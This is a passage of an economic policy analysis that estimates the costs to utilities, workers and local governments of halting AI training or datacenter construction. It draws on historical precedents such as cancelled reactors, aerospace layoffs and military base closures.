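If the lines cost AEP Ohio $100 million a year in write-offs, interest, profit and upkeep, the departed customer's payments would cover that amount until the end of year 12. Other customers would then have to pay for the lines, which would still have $700 million to be written off. If the datacenter's owner went bankrupt and paid nothing more, the collateral would cover the costs for about five and a half years, and other customers would start paying midway through year 10. Split equally among AEP Ohio's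 1.5 million customers, $100 million a year is about $67 each per year.

That is the cost if nobody else uses the lines. Another datacenter or a factory might take them over, and the tariff lets a customer ask AEP Ohio to reassign up to a quarter of the customer's capacity. Power Magazine reports that the settlement requires AEP Ohio to record exit fees and seized collateral as a liability, not keep them as extra profit, to avoid collecting the cost of the lines twice.

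### Reactors, turbines and 20-year contracts

Technology companies have made even longer commitments to power plants. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years, which gave its owner, Constellation, a reason to restart it. Google signed a 25-year agreement in 2025 to support the restart of the Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa. Meta agreed to buy the output of a reactor that was already running in Clinton, Illinois, for 20 years.

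Of these, a running reactor would have the easiest power to sell, because it already has a grid connection and its fuel is cheap, but the buyer would still lose money if market prices fell. The Three Mile Island reactor can produce 835 megawatts, or about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year if it runs 90 percent of the time. If Microsoft had agreed to pay $100 a megawatt-hour and could resell the power for only $60, it would lose about $263 million a year. Microsoft could afford that, and households would not have to cover it. If a halt came before a restart was finished and the buyer tried to withdraw, the owner would be hit harder. Such plants can find customers outside the technology industry, as when rural electric cooperatives agreed to buy power from the restarted Palisades reactor in Michigan.

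Undelivered gas turbines would probably find buyers too. GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and utilities faced waits of several years for turbines to replace coal plants or meet other demand. The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook lists shortages of power equipment and delays in grid connections among the limits on datacenter growth. The agency expects datacenters to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. It also expects some projects planned for places such as Texas and Northern Virginia never to be built, because they far exceed what the local grids can support.

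A finished gas plant is less flexible because it is hard to move. In Louisiana, regulators allowed the utility Entergy to build three plants totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, mainly to serve Meta's Hyperion campus. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, but gas plants commonly run for 30 or more. Entergy's other customers could use the power if their demand grew. Otherwise, they would be left with plants they did not need.

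Power plants that supply a single data center campus and have no grid connection would be worth much less to anyone else. New reactor designs might also struggle to find buyers. Google has agreed to buy power from reactors that the startup Kairos Power has yet to build, and few other customers would pay extra for power from an early model.

### What happened when utilities cancelled reactors

American utilities overbuilt on a much larger scale in the 1970s. Electricity use had grown about 7 percent a year for decades, and utilities ordered reactors expecting that to continue. From 1973 to 1982, electricity use grew only a little over 2 percent a year. Construction costs and interest rates also rose, and utilities cancelled about 100 reactors between 1972 and 1982.

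Regulators often split the losses between customers and shareholders. They commonly let a utility recover its spending from customers over about ten years, without earning a profit on the unpaid balance. At an interest rate of 8 percent, ten yearly payments of $100 million are worth $671 million today, so customers would bear about two-thirds of a $1 billion loss and shareholders a third. Some states were tougher on utilities. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania bar utilities from charging customers for cancelled reactors, even though the decision to start them had been reasonable.

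Contracts did not always protect lenders. In the 1970s, 88 public utilities in the Pacific Northwest signed take-or-pay contracts for two reactors, promising to pay for them whether or not they ran. The Washington Public Power Supply System cancelled both reactors in 1982. In 1983, the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to make that promise, and the system defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

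Technology companies clearly have the authority to sign power contracts, but some may not have the money to honor them after a halt, so collateral is more valuable than a long contract with a financially weak customer. In other respects, the AI case looks milder than that of a half-built reactor, which produces nothing, because a finished transmission line or gas plant can serve other customers.

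### Would bills rise or fall?

People who expect bills to rise point to fixed costs. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $2 billion a year and sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A datacenter arrives, uses 7 billion kilowatt-hours and adds $400 million a year to those costs. The charge falls to 8.9 cents because the datacenter also pays part of the original $2 billion. If it leaves and the new costs remain, the charge rises to 12 cents. Exit payments that covered the $400 million would bring it back to 10 cents. Other customers would lose their savings but be no worse off than before the datacenter came.

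The opposite view is that datacenters have made power scarce, so a halt would make it cheaper. PJM uses auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor linked nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to datacenters. The datacenter share is more than $100 a year for each of PJM's 66 million residents, including what businesses pay.

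Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, mostly blame the auctions for a roughly 20 percent rise in PJM bills. They estimate that errors in PJM's model of supply and demand will cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm sells a rival energy model, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Auction design and rising demand can also both be responsible, since a badly designed auction may turn a moderate rise in demand into a large rise in price. If so, a fall in demand might also cut prices sharply.

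PJM buys capacity based on forecasts, so a halt could affect auctions before any datacenter closed. This year PJM planned to buy extra power supplies after it missed its target for spare capacity. It delayed the purchase when FERC objected to how it would divide the costs (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers. Analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) say the purchase could now be as small as 630 megawatts instead of 6,800.

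Relief would still take time to reach households, because the auctions set prices well before the years they cover. Some of it might not last if a halt stopped new plants from being built, because PJM would then have less spare capacity when other demand grew. *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026) argues that more than 55 gigawatts of new plants have cleared PJM's connection process but need datacenter contracts and transmission lines. Thomas leads a trade group for power producers, who want those contracts.

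Cheaper wholesale power also helps households less where a utility owns the plants. During the 1980s, many American utilities had a surplus of power, but their customers kept paying for the plants that had created it. After a halt, bills would probably fall eventually in states such as Ohio, where independent producers would absorb much of the loss. They would be more likely to rise in Louisiana, unless other customers needed the power or Meta kept paying for it. The cost of unneeded transmission lines would remain in both states.

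### Stopping training or stopping construction

A training halt would remove only part of the demand from existing datacenters. If half of the country's 50 gigawatts of datacenter capacity serves AI and 30 percent of that half goes to frontier training, demand would fall by at most 7.5 gigawatts, about 1 percent of the national record peak. Demand would recover as customers took over the chips. Under a tariff like AEP Ohio's, a campus that cut its use by 30 percent would still pay for 85 percent of its contracted capacity, so the utility would lose little of its revenue from delivering power.

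A construction moratorium would leave today's demand in place but stop it from growing. PJM has said datacenter demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026). Without that growth, utilities could cancel lines and plants they had not started, which is much cheaper than paying for unused ones. The main losses would come from equipment already under construction and from power prices falling short of what producers expected, which explains why Vistra's shares fell so sharply in November.

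A halt with chip controls could be the hardest scenario for utilities. In Ohio, minimum charges begin once the grid connection is ready, so the developer in the one-gigawatt example above would owe at least $51 million in the first year even if it could not get chips for its new building. If the developer defaulted, the utility would have to rely on the collateral the developer had posted.

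## What happened to displaced defense workers, and what would happen to AI workers?

The people who build and run datacenters rarely have protection like the collateral a utility can demand in case a datacenter leaves. How they fared after a halt would depend on how easily they could find similar work. Since 1945, three large groups of Americans have faced this problem when military spending fell, and the federal government treated them very differently.

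### Veterans and the GI Bill

Congress passed the Servicemen's Readjustment Act, known as the GI Bill, in June 1944, more than a year before Japan surrendered. It offered unemployed veterans $20 a week, a little under half the average factory wage, for up to 52 weeks. It also paid up to $500 a year toward tuition, enough for almost any university at the time, plus a monthly living allowance. Veterans with long service could study for four years.

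Close to 9 million of some 16 million veterans drew the unemployment allowance before it ended for most in 1949. Claims were heaviest in 1946 and 1947. The government paid nearly $4 billion, or about 22 weeks of payments per claimant, so most claimants stopped well before their year of benefits ran out.

About 7.8 million veterans used the education and training benefits, but only 2.2 million went to college. Another 3.5 million attended other schools, and the rest trained on the job or on farms. College enrollment peaked in 1947, when veterans made up nearly half of all students. The allowance probably mattered more in the first winter of peace, because it gave veterans time to rest or consider their options before they took a job.

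War workers did not get these benefits, and many could expect a pay cut. Woytinsky (1946), in *Postwar Economic Perspectives*, calculated from wages at the time that someone who moved from a machinery or steel plant to a textile mill would lose about 40 percent of their hourly pay. Moving from a factory to construction or retail would cut pay by 15 percent, and a woman who left a factory for domestic service would earn less than half as much as before.

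The GI Bill's success is hard to separate from its timing. The veterans it served had three advantages that the next group lacked. Most were young, few had spent long enough in a military specialty to be stuck in it, and employers were short of workers when they came home.

### Aerospace engineers around 1970

At the end of the 1960s, NASA was spending less on Apollo, the Pentagon was cutting aerospace orders as the United States withdrew from Vietnam, and airlines had stopped buying planes. Boeing cut its Seattle-area workforce from about 80,000 at the start of 1970 to 37,000 in October 1971. Unemployment in the area reached roughly 12 to 14 percent, at least double the national rate.

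In March 1971 Congress also stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner. On April 2 President Nixon authorized the Technology Mobilization and Reemployment Program, with $42 million to help engineers, scientists and technicians find work. Between 75,000 and 100,000 of them were unemployed. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), compared the program's goals with its results in *Reemployment Assistance For Engineers, Scientists, And Technicians*.

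| Type of help | People, two-year goal | People helped by March 1973 | Budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to travel to interviews (up to $500) | 10,000 | 4,594 | $5 million | $0.9 million |
| Moving grants (up to $1,200) | 10,000 | 1,819 | $10 million | $1.1 million |
| Retraining | 10,000 | 3,952 | $25 million | $5.6 million |

The Labor Department reported that it had helped nearly 30,000 of the 50,000 people registered with it find jobs. GAO found that the number helped was too high because local offices had counted people who found work on their own and some who had never registered.

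Money was evidently not the main constraint. Local offices looked for jobs mostly in places where aerospace had just collapsed. Over five months, the Los Angeles office contacted about 180 employers, found 316 openings and sent 1,025 people to apply for them. Only 26 got jobs, partly because other agencies were sending applicants to the same employers and partly because many employers were only collecting names for later. In New Orleans, most of the openings GAO sampled had attracted no referrals.

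Many engineers would not have moved anyway. A private employment agency told GAO that about half of those on its books refused to relocate, although officials had assumed that aerospace workers followed contracts around the country. Others put off searching because they hoped their old employers would call them back. The typical participant was between 35 and 54, had 11 to 20 years of highly specialized experience, and had earned $10,000 to $15,000 a year. In early data, most of those who found work took a pay cut, averaging about $2,500, or 17 to 25 percent of the typical earlier salary.

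Civilian employers had doubts too. Time reported that some want ads ruled out anyone with aerospace experience because aerospace engineers had a reputation for demanding the most advanced parts and ignoring the cost. One laid-off engineer who had taken a job with a state highway department still considered himself "essentially" unemployed.

Retraining worked when someone had identified the jobs first. In one set of courses that grew out of a study of promising industries, 302 of the 329 people who enrolled had found work by January 1973, most of it related to their training. When GAO followed up on 20 engineers who had retrained as high school mathematics teachers, only two were teaching mathematics and eight were unemployed. A large school district nearby had 25 openings for mathematics teachers, but the employment office didn't know about them.

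### California after the Cold War

David Hensley, a forecaster at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that aerospace had gone into free fall after 1968 but "probably won't go into one" this time. By February 1993, California had lost more than 130,000 of the 376,200 aerospace jobs it had in 1988.

The Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Layoffs Lead to Chronic Joblessness* describes a study by Paul Ong and Janette Lawrence of UCLA, the first to track the people who lost those jobs. By 1991, half of those who lost their jobs in 1989 were out of work or living outside California. About a third had found new jobs, often in shops and services, but earned 33 percent less. In Los Angeles County, only 17 percent had found aerospace work at close to their old pay.

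RAND's *Life After Cutbacks* examined whether aerospace workers had suffered more than a comparison group of workers who made other durable goods, meaning long-lasting products such as machinery. A follow-up article, *Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers*, used California's administrative records and found that some aerospace workers suffered substantially, but that their experiences were not appreciably different from those of the comparison group. It therefore questioned whether defense workers should get special help.

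Two of the RAND researchers, Schoeni and Dardia (1997), also measured losses across California's economy in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers in the 1990s*. They followed 833,004 workers from 1989 to 1994 and estimated the long-run loss at 17 to 25 percent of earnings. The estimate covers many industries, not just aerospace.

The UCLA and RAND findings are compatible. Aerospace workers did badly, and so did other factory workers who lost jobs in California during a deep recession. Neither finding shows whether moving away helped. An engineer who took a better job in Arizona looks the same in one state's employment records as one who never worked again, so some of the missing half may have done well.

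The dispute is about what to conclude from the similarity between displaced defense workers and other displaced factory workers. Powers and Markusen (1999), in *A Just Transition?*, conclude that all of them needed better help. They estimate that most people who lost defense jobs between 1987 and 1997 ended up in lower-paid work that did not use their skills, and that a sizable minority lost at least half their earnings. RAND's comparison is a good argument against giving defense workers priority over other factory workers, but it does not show that either group needed no help.

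The federal government gave priority to its own employees. The Congressional Budget Office counted about 2.8 million military personnel and civilian defense employees in 1992, and 2.7 million defense-related jobs in private companies. According to Powers and Markusen, the government's main conversion initiative spent $3.4 billion from 1993 to 1997 on people leaving military and civilian defense jobs in government, and $159 million on retraining and re-employing workers from private companies. Private industry lost 1.4 million defense-related jobs between 1987 and 1996, so the $159 million came to about $114 per lost job.

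Private-sector workers could also use general programs for the unemployed, but courses typically lasted 9 to 12 weeks and ordinary unemployment benefits ran out after 26 weeks. Unlike a veteran in 1946, an engineer who wanted to spend two years learning a new profession had to find another way to cover living expenses.

### Who recovered quickly?

Powers and Markusen collected results from four groups of laid-off defense and aerospace workers.

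| Workers | Back in work | Typical fall in wages |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys, New Jersey | 27% after 1 year | 46% |
| McDonnell Douglas, St. Louis | 45% after 1 year | 44% |
| Defense workers in Maine, Massachusetts and Vermont | 49% after 18 months | 20–40% |
| Union members at Lockheed Martin in Georgia and Boeing in Seattle | 65% | 20% |

These groups are not strictly comparable, partly because half of the Unisys workers were in retraining after a year and 23 percent of the union members had returned to their old employers. Still, people who could keep doing roughly the same job kept more of their pay. Among the union members, 42 percent found production work again, compared with 13 percent of the Unisys workers.

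Specialization hurt engineers as well. In the UCLA study, 41 percent of engineers laid off in 1991 and 1992 were unemployed for at least 27 weeks. *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers* (Thomas and Ong, 2002) also found long unemployment and lower pay among California's aerospace engineers. A degree helps less if every employer that needs that expertise is cutting back.

Older workers fared worse. In the UCLA study, 42 percent of those over 55 faced long-term unemployment. Some of the disadvantage comes from long service with one employer rather than age itself. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan report in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* that high-seniority workers who lost jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s were still earning about 25 percent less than expected five years later. Losses were larger for workers with many years of service, workers from declining industries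 and workers in places where employment was falling, such as Pittsburgh.

The job market may matter most, because it affects all displaced workers at once. GAO concluded that a program like the 1971 one might do better when only one industry was shrinking and the rest of the economy was fairly strong. An AI halt could meet that condition if most other industries kept growing, but a crash in share prices would make that much less likely.

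### How many people work on the AI buildout?

Official statistics do not count AI jobs separately, so any total is an estimate. Construction employs the most people directly. Meta expected its Hyperion campus to need 5,000 construction workers at the peak, or 2,500 per gigawatt. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, needed about 6,000 for 1.2 gigawatts, or 5,000 per gigawatt. At these ratios, the 36 gigawatts under construction in the United States in 2026 would need between 90,000 and 180,000 workers. This range overstates the number on site at any one time, because projects peak at different times, but it leaves out people who build power plants or make electrical equipment.

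Datacenters need far fewer people once they are built. Meta expected Hyperion to provide about 500 permanent jobs, a tenth of its peak construction workforce. At 250 jobs per gigawatt, the country's 50 gigawatts of datacenters would employ only 12,500 people. Older and smaller sites need more staff for their size, so the true number is probably in the tens of thousands. The Census Bureau counted about 501,000 workers in 2023, but its figure covers the whole data processing and web hosting industry, including many office workers.

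Most of the people who make the chips and servers work abroad. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, employs more than 80,000 people, though many of them make chips for phones and other products. Nvidia, which designs the chips, had 36,000 employees worldwide in early 2025.

Frontier researchers are the smallest group. MIRI estimates that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to the research it would restrict. Even the upper end of that range is smaller than the number of American engineers, scientists and technicians out of work in 1971, when the labor force was half its present size.

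These numbers support Capital Economics' view that few American technology jobs depend directly on the buildout. According to EconoTimes, the firm argues that imported hardware and limited technology hiring would cushion the labor market. Capital Economics also expects AI investment to fall in 2028 even without a halt, so some of these jobs may be temporary anyway.

Many more people could lose work indirectly. By a common rule of thumb, each 1 percent of lost output raises the unemployment rate by about half a point. The earlier estimate was that a training halt would reduce GDP by 0.4 to 1.4 percent, before any response from the Federal Reserve. That would add 0.2 to 0.7 points to the unemployment rate, or about 340,000 to 1.2 million people in a labor force of 170 million. At the upper end, two-thirds of the lost output would come from shareholders spending less. A waiter or a car salesman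 might therefore be more likely to lose a job than a datacenter technician, but wouldn't be helped by a program for AI workers.

### What each group would do

| Group | Paced training | Training halt | Halt with chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction trades | Little change | Finish current projects, then find fewer new ones | Layoffs partway through projects that cannot get chips |
| Permanent datacenter staff | Little change | Mostly keep their jobs as customers take over the chips | Some move to declared datacenters, and monitoring creates new jobs |
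| Chip and equipment makers | Slower growth in orders | Falling orders, mostly abroad | Steep cuts until governments can track new chips |
| Frontier researchers | More safety and testing work | Move to inference, products and research below the limit | Legally barred from part of their field |

Like the engineers of 1971, AI researchers have a rare skill that few employers want, but they would be losing work in better circumstances. Many are young, most can program and analyze data, and under a training halt their own employers would still need people to make existing AI models cheaper and more useful. Their largest loss might be financial, since much of their wealth is in their employers' shares, which fall furthest in McCluskey's model of a pause.

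Research restrictions would be harder on AI researchers than a limit on training runs. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research that could advance AI toward superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Research into training a powerful model with a hundredth of the usual computing would presumably do both. MIRI hopes to keep the restrictions narrow enough that they would hardly affect other fields, which would leave researchers free to work in biology, finance or ordinary software. Still, someone who had spent ten years making training more efficient would have to stop using the expertise that employers had paid for.

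Governments could afford to pay such a small group generously. Paying 30,000 researchers $200,000 a year would cost $6 billion annually, less than 1 percent of what the United States now spends each year on datacenters and their equipment. Many researchers would still take a large pay cut, and the payments would look unfair to a laid-off electrician. The reason to make them would be to keep researchers from continuing restricted work in secret or in a country outside the agreement.

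### Could electricians find other work?

Electricians have an advantage because their skills are useful in almost any building. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 819,000 of them in 2024 and projected roughly 81,000 openings a year over the following decade, many to replace people who retire or change occupation. If electricians make up 40 percent of datacenter construction crews, or 36,000 to 72,000 people, and half of them eventually lose their jobs in a halt, 18,000 to 36,000 would need work. That equals about three to five months of normal openings.

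That is too optimistic as a forecast. New electricians compete for the same openings, and the projection did not account for a halt. Most other construction is also weak, and some of the power industry's building work could disappear along with the datacenters it serves.

A halt would bring back some of the projects that datacenters had crowded out, but not those that lack tenants. Housing might eventually provide work too, though wiring apartments usually pays less than installing high-voltage equipment on a rushed datacenter, where workers get overtime and travel allowances.

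Most experienced electricians would probably find work within a year if the rest of the economy held up, though often for less money. Many already travel from project to project, so they may be more willing to move than the aerospace engineers were. Apprentices would be more vulnerable because they need four or five years of paid work to qualify, and contractors with fewer projects take on fewer trainees.

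Capital Economics expects the boom to end gradually, which would give these workers time to move between projects. A halt with chip controls could put thousands of them out of work at several large sites in the same month. The 1971 program suggests that the most useful help would then be current information about jobs in other states and enough money to get there, provided well before anyone designed a retraining course.

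## Which places would be hit hardest, and how long do such losses last?

A cut too small to notice in national output can do lasting damage to the region around a cancelled project, because houses, shops and school budgets cannot move to another state as electricians can. Southern California after 1989 is among the best-documented American examples.

### Southern California after the Cold War

Los Angeles County had 60 percent of California's aerospace jobs when a national recession began in July 1990. By the end of 1993 it had lost 85,000 of them, or 42 percent, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *California Recession and Recovery* (1994). Total employment in the Los Angeles area fell by 11.1 percent, compared with 1.7 percent nationally. *The Bay Area Economy* (Daly and Doms 2003) gives a later estimate of 513,500 lost jobs, or 12.3 percent. The decline lasted 44 months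 and took employment back to its 1985 level.

The next table shows how long recovery took. The job figures come from the *All Employees* series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, and the house prices come from *A Brief Examination of Previous House Price Declines* (Weiher, 2009). FRED's definition of aerospace is narrower than the one the San Francisco Fed used.

| Measure | Starting point | Worst point | Back to starting level |
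|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace jobs, Los Angeles County | 130,100 (1990) | 38,400 (2017) | Not by 2025 (52,200) |
| Private-sector jobs, Los Angeles and Orange counties | 4.70 million (1990) | 4.23 million (1994) | 1999 |
| Unemployment, Riverside and San Bernardino counties | 6.3% (1990) | 11.0% (1993) | 1998 |
| House prices after inflation, Los Angeles | Peak in late 1989 | −37% (1997) | 2003 |

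The region recovered by growing other industries. Private employment passed its 1990 level in 1999, when aerospace had less than half its 1990 workforce. Many people had left by then. California's net migration from other states went from a gain of 130,000 people in 1988 to a loss of 150,000 in 1993.

A slump that starts in one county's factories can do more harm in the next county's housing market. In Southern California, unemployment did not closely follow the defense contracts. In March 1992 the rate was 7.3 percent nationally and 9.0 percent in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). It was only 5.5 percent in Orange County, which also had a large aerospace industry, and 9.8 percent in Riverside and San Bernardino, where builders had been putting up new suburbs and the Air Force was closing two bases.

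Los Angeles lost more than five jobs in all for each aerospace job it lost, but defense cuts did not cause all of those losses. Developers had also built too many offices, and construction employment fell by 27 percent. The San Francisco Fed cites a Berkeley study in which defense cuts and their knock-on effects could explain about half of California's 614,000 lost jobs, with construction accounting for another fifth. Since the state lost 136,000 aerospace jobs, that implies a little over two jobs lost in all for each aerospace job. Some economists blamed high taxes and regulation instead, but the San Francisco Fed thought those mattered more for long-run growth because they predated the recession.

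House prices are weaker evidence of the effect of defense cuts, because they had soared in the 1980s and would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Still, prices in Los Angeles took thirteen and a half years to regain their peak, compared with just under eleven in the median city in Weiher's data. In Norwich–New London, Connecticut, a center of submarine building, they took fifteen and a half.

### Why the Pacific Coast kept its wartime growth

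The Pacific Coast had faced a much larger cut in 1945. Shipyards and aircraft plants had drawn in hundreds of thousands of workers. Most stayed after the orders stopped, although many forecasters had expected them to go home. California's population grew from 6.9 million in 1940 to 10.6 million in 1950.

The economic historian Paul Rhode argues that the newcomers made the growth last. Before the war, the region had too few customers to justify many large factories, so it bought manufactured goods from the East. The wartime migration made the market big enough for companies to produce locally, and the new plants employed people who might otherwise have left. Renewed military orders during the Korean War also helped, but the region had kept most of its gains by then.

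During World War II, the US government built factories outside the big cities, partly to make them harder to attack. *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) compares counties that received these plants with similar counties that did not. The counties with plants still had more well-paid manufacturing jobs decades later. Men born there before the war earned about 2.5 percent more a year as adults, or roughly $1,200 in 2020 dollars.

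Datacenters are unlikely to leave the same legacy. A bomber plant employed thousands of local people and could make something else after the war. Meta's Hyperion campus would have only about 500 permanent jobs, too few to create a new local market of the kind Rhode describes. Its power lines might attract a factory, but the datacenter would bring it few customers.

### What a regional multiplier measures

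*Fiscal Stimulus in a Monetary Union* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2014) provides the usual measure of how military spending affects a region's economy. It uses records of military purchases in each state from 1966 to 2006. National buildups affect states very unevenly. When military spending rises by 1 percent of national output, it rises by about 3 percent of state output in California but only half a percent in Illinois. The federal government does not start a buildup because California is doing worse than Illinois, so the later difference in their growth is reasonable evidence of the spending's effect.

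The estimated multiplier is about 1.5, meaning that a state that receives extra military spending worth 1 percent of its output grows by about 1.5 percent *relative to other states*. The comparison is relative because all states share a central bank and a federal tax system, whose effects reach every state. Suppose a country has two regions of equal size, the government cuts spending only in region A, and the central bank responds by lowering interest rates everywhere. The lower rates support output in both regions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the rate cut reduces the national loss.

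| Change, % of output | Region A | Region B | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | −1.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Effect of the cut alone | −1.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Effect of lower interest rates | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Total output | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.35 |

Region A ends up 1.5 percent behind region B, so the regional multiplier is 1.5. But a spending cut of 0.5 percent of national output lowers that output by only 0.35 percent, so the national multiplier is 0.7. Lower interest rates support output in both regions, so comparing the regions doesn't capture their effect. If interest rates were stuck at zero, the national multiplier could be much higher.

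The 1.5 figure can therefore help estimate how far a datacenter county would fall behind its neighbors, but using it to estimate the national cost of a halt would be misleading. Even locally, it should apply only to money that would have been spent in the area, such as construction crews' everyday purchases, and not to the cost of servers brought in from elsewhere.

### Why base closures did less damage than feared

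The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2011) finds that closing a base often caused distress at first, but generally not the dire effects that communities had predicted. Rural areas suffered more and recovered more slowly.

Hooker and Knetter (2001), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of Military Base Closures*, examined employment and income in counties where bases closed between 1971 and 1994. Their multipliers are mostly below one, so a county typically lost fewer jobs in total than the base had provided. Most of the jobs lost were the military jobs themselves, which moved elsewhere with the people who held them, and income per person hardly changed.

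Soldiers who transferred to another base did not compete for work in the old town, whereas laid-off aerospace engineers usually stayed in Los Angeles for a while with a mortgage and no salary. Bases also had their own housing, shops and clinics, so they bought less from local businesses than one would expect from their payrolls. Closing a base also frees its runways, buildings and land for other employers, although cleaning up pollution can delay this for years.

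The results for military personnel cuts are less comforting. In *The Local Economic Impacts of Military Personnel*, Zou (2018) studied the reductions between 1988 and 2000 using synthetic control, which compares each affected area with a weighted mix of other areas that had followed the same path before the cuts. Zou finds that local civilian employment and rents fell substantially. Wages changed little because fewer people moved in and the workforce shrank along with the number of jobs.

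These findings are compatible because a place can lose many jobs without much change in income per person if its population shrinks too. The people who stay and work may be nearly as well off as before, while landlords and homeowners lose money. Local governments can also suffer. When American troops left Germany after the Cold War, their host towns lost about one local job for every two soldiers who left, and balanced their budgets by cutting spending and raising business and property taxes.

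### Construction towns and lab towns

Like soldiers, many datacenter construction workers come from elsewhere and leave when the work ends, which limits the harm to the local economy. About 6,000 people built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, a metropolitan area with about 80,000 jobs. If they had all been local residents, the area would have lost more than 7 percent of its jobs when that work ended. By comparison, aerospace layoffs directly eliminated about 2 percent of jobs in Los Angeles. But many of Abilene's workers were going to leave once they finished the campus, so a halt would mostly make them leave sooner or cancel a later phase.

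Zou's results suggest that the owners of apartments, motels and trailer parks would then have the most to lose, especially those who had borrowed to house the crews. Midland, another West Texas city, is the worst precedent in Weiher's data. After the oil boom ended, inflation-adjusted house prices there fell 56 percent between 1982 and 2000 and had not recovered by 2009. However, Midland had many permanent oil jobs to lose, while a finished datacenter employs few people.

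San Francisco is exposed for different reasons. Several frontier labs have offices there, and many residents own shares in them. Daly and Doms report that when spending on information technology collapsed after 2000, the Bay Area lost 350,000 jobs, 9.5 percent of its total, in under three years. Half of the lost jobs were outside the technology sector. The slump was nearly as severe as the one in Los Angeles, but it erased only the gains since early 1998, and the region kept its universities, skilled workers and venture capital. Austin lost more than a third of its technology jobs while employment in its other industries grew strongly, so a severe loss in one industry need not pull down the rest of a city.

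Under a training halt, the Bay Area would lose some research jobs and a lot of paper wealth, but the labs would still have customers. But if research restrictions lasted for decades, it would be harder to assume that the industry would recover as it did after 2003.

### Counties that depend on server taxes

Military bases pay no local property tax, so closing one can eventually add to a county's tax base. Datacenters can provide a large share of a county's tax base, and Loudoun County, Virginia, depends on them more than almost any other place. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that the county claims to have the world's highest concentration of datacenters.

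Datacenters should bring Loudoun County $1.3 billion in tax revenue this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). That is about 45 percent of all local taxes, according to the *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), an analysis of the county's figures by the Loudoun Coalition, a civic group. Datacenters also account for 69 percent of this year's increase in local taxes.

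Most of Loudoun County's tax revenue from datacenters comes from the equipment inside them, Bisnow reports, and the county lowers the taxable value of that equipment quickly as it ages. Revenue therefore depends on companies continually buying new servers, and it can fall even if no datacenter closes. Loudoun had a $60 million shortfall some years ago, and Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* traces a missed forecast to slower equipment upgrades, mainly because of grid problems.

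A simple model shows what could happen if building stopped but existing sites kept running. Assume that the county taxes servers on 50 percent of their cost in the first year, then 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and then nothing. If companies spend the same amount *P* every year, the taxable value is

(0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) × *P* = 1.5*P*.

Also assume that half of the purchases are for new datacenters, half replace old machines, and equipment provides $1 billion of the $1.3 billion.

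| Years after building stops | Annual loss if replacement continues | Annual loss if all purchases stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $170 million (17%) | $330 million (33%) |
| 2 | $300 million (30%) | $600 million (60%) |
| 3 | $400 million (40%) | $800 million (80%) |
| 5 | $500 million (50%) | $1 billion (100%) |

The middle column is a fair guess for a construction moratorium, though it may be too pessimistic, because companies that could not build might put better chips into their existing datacenters. A training halt could produce a similar loss if owners kept old servers longer. Loudoun has some protection from a training halt, since datacenters close to cities do more inference and ordinary cloud work than remote training campuses do. If the halt came with chip controls, revenue might follow the right-hand column until governments let owners replace their chips.

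In the middle column, the loss after five years equals about 17 percent of Loudoun's local taxes. The county taxes real estate at 80.5 cents per $100 of value, and its budget figures, reported by Blue Ridge Leader, imply that each additional cent raises less than $29 million. Replacing $500 million through this tax would mean raising the rate by more than 17 cents, which would add nearly $1,400 a year to the bill on an $800,000 house.

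Loudoun has begun to prepare because officials expect the buildout to end even without a halt. The reserve fund that Data Center Dynamics describes would hold a little over $70 million, less than half of the first year's loss. The county could free up more money by postponing some of the roads and schools in its construction budget. It plans to put $1.25 billion of local taxes into building projects between fiscal 2027 and 2032, up from $903 million in an earlier six-year plan, and is using datacenter money to avoid borrowing. This year's 234 new staff positions and $105 million increase in local funding for schools would be harder to reverse.

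Prince William County, next door, is at an earlier stage. Its datacenters paid $293.7 million in taxes for 2024, 77 percent more than the year before, according to the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). Buildings and land accounted for $144.2 million of that and equipment for $147.1 million. If equipment taxes fell by half, as in the model, the county would lose about $74 million a year.

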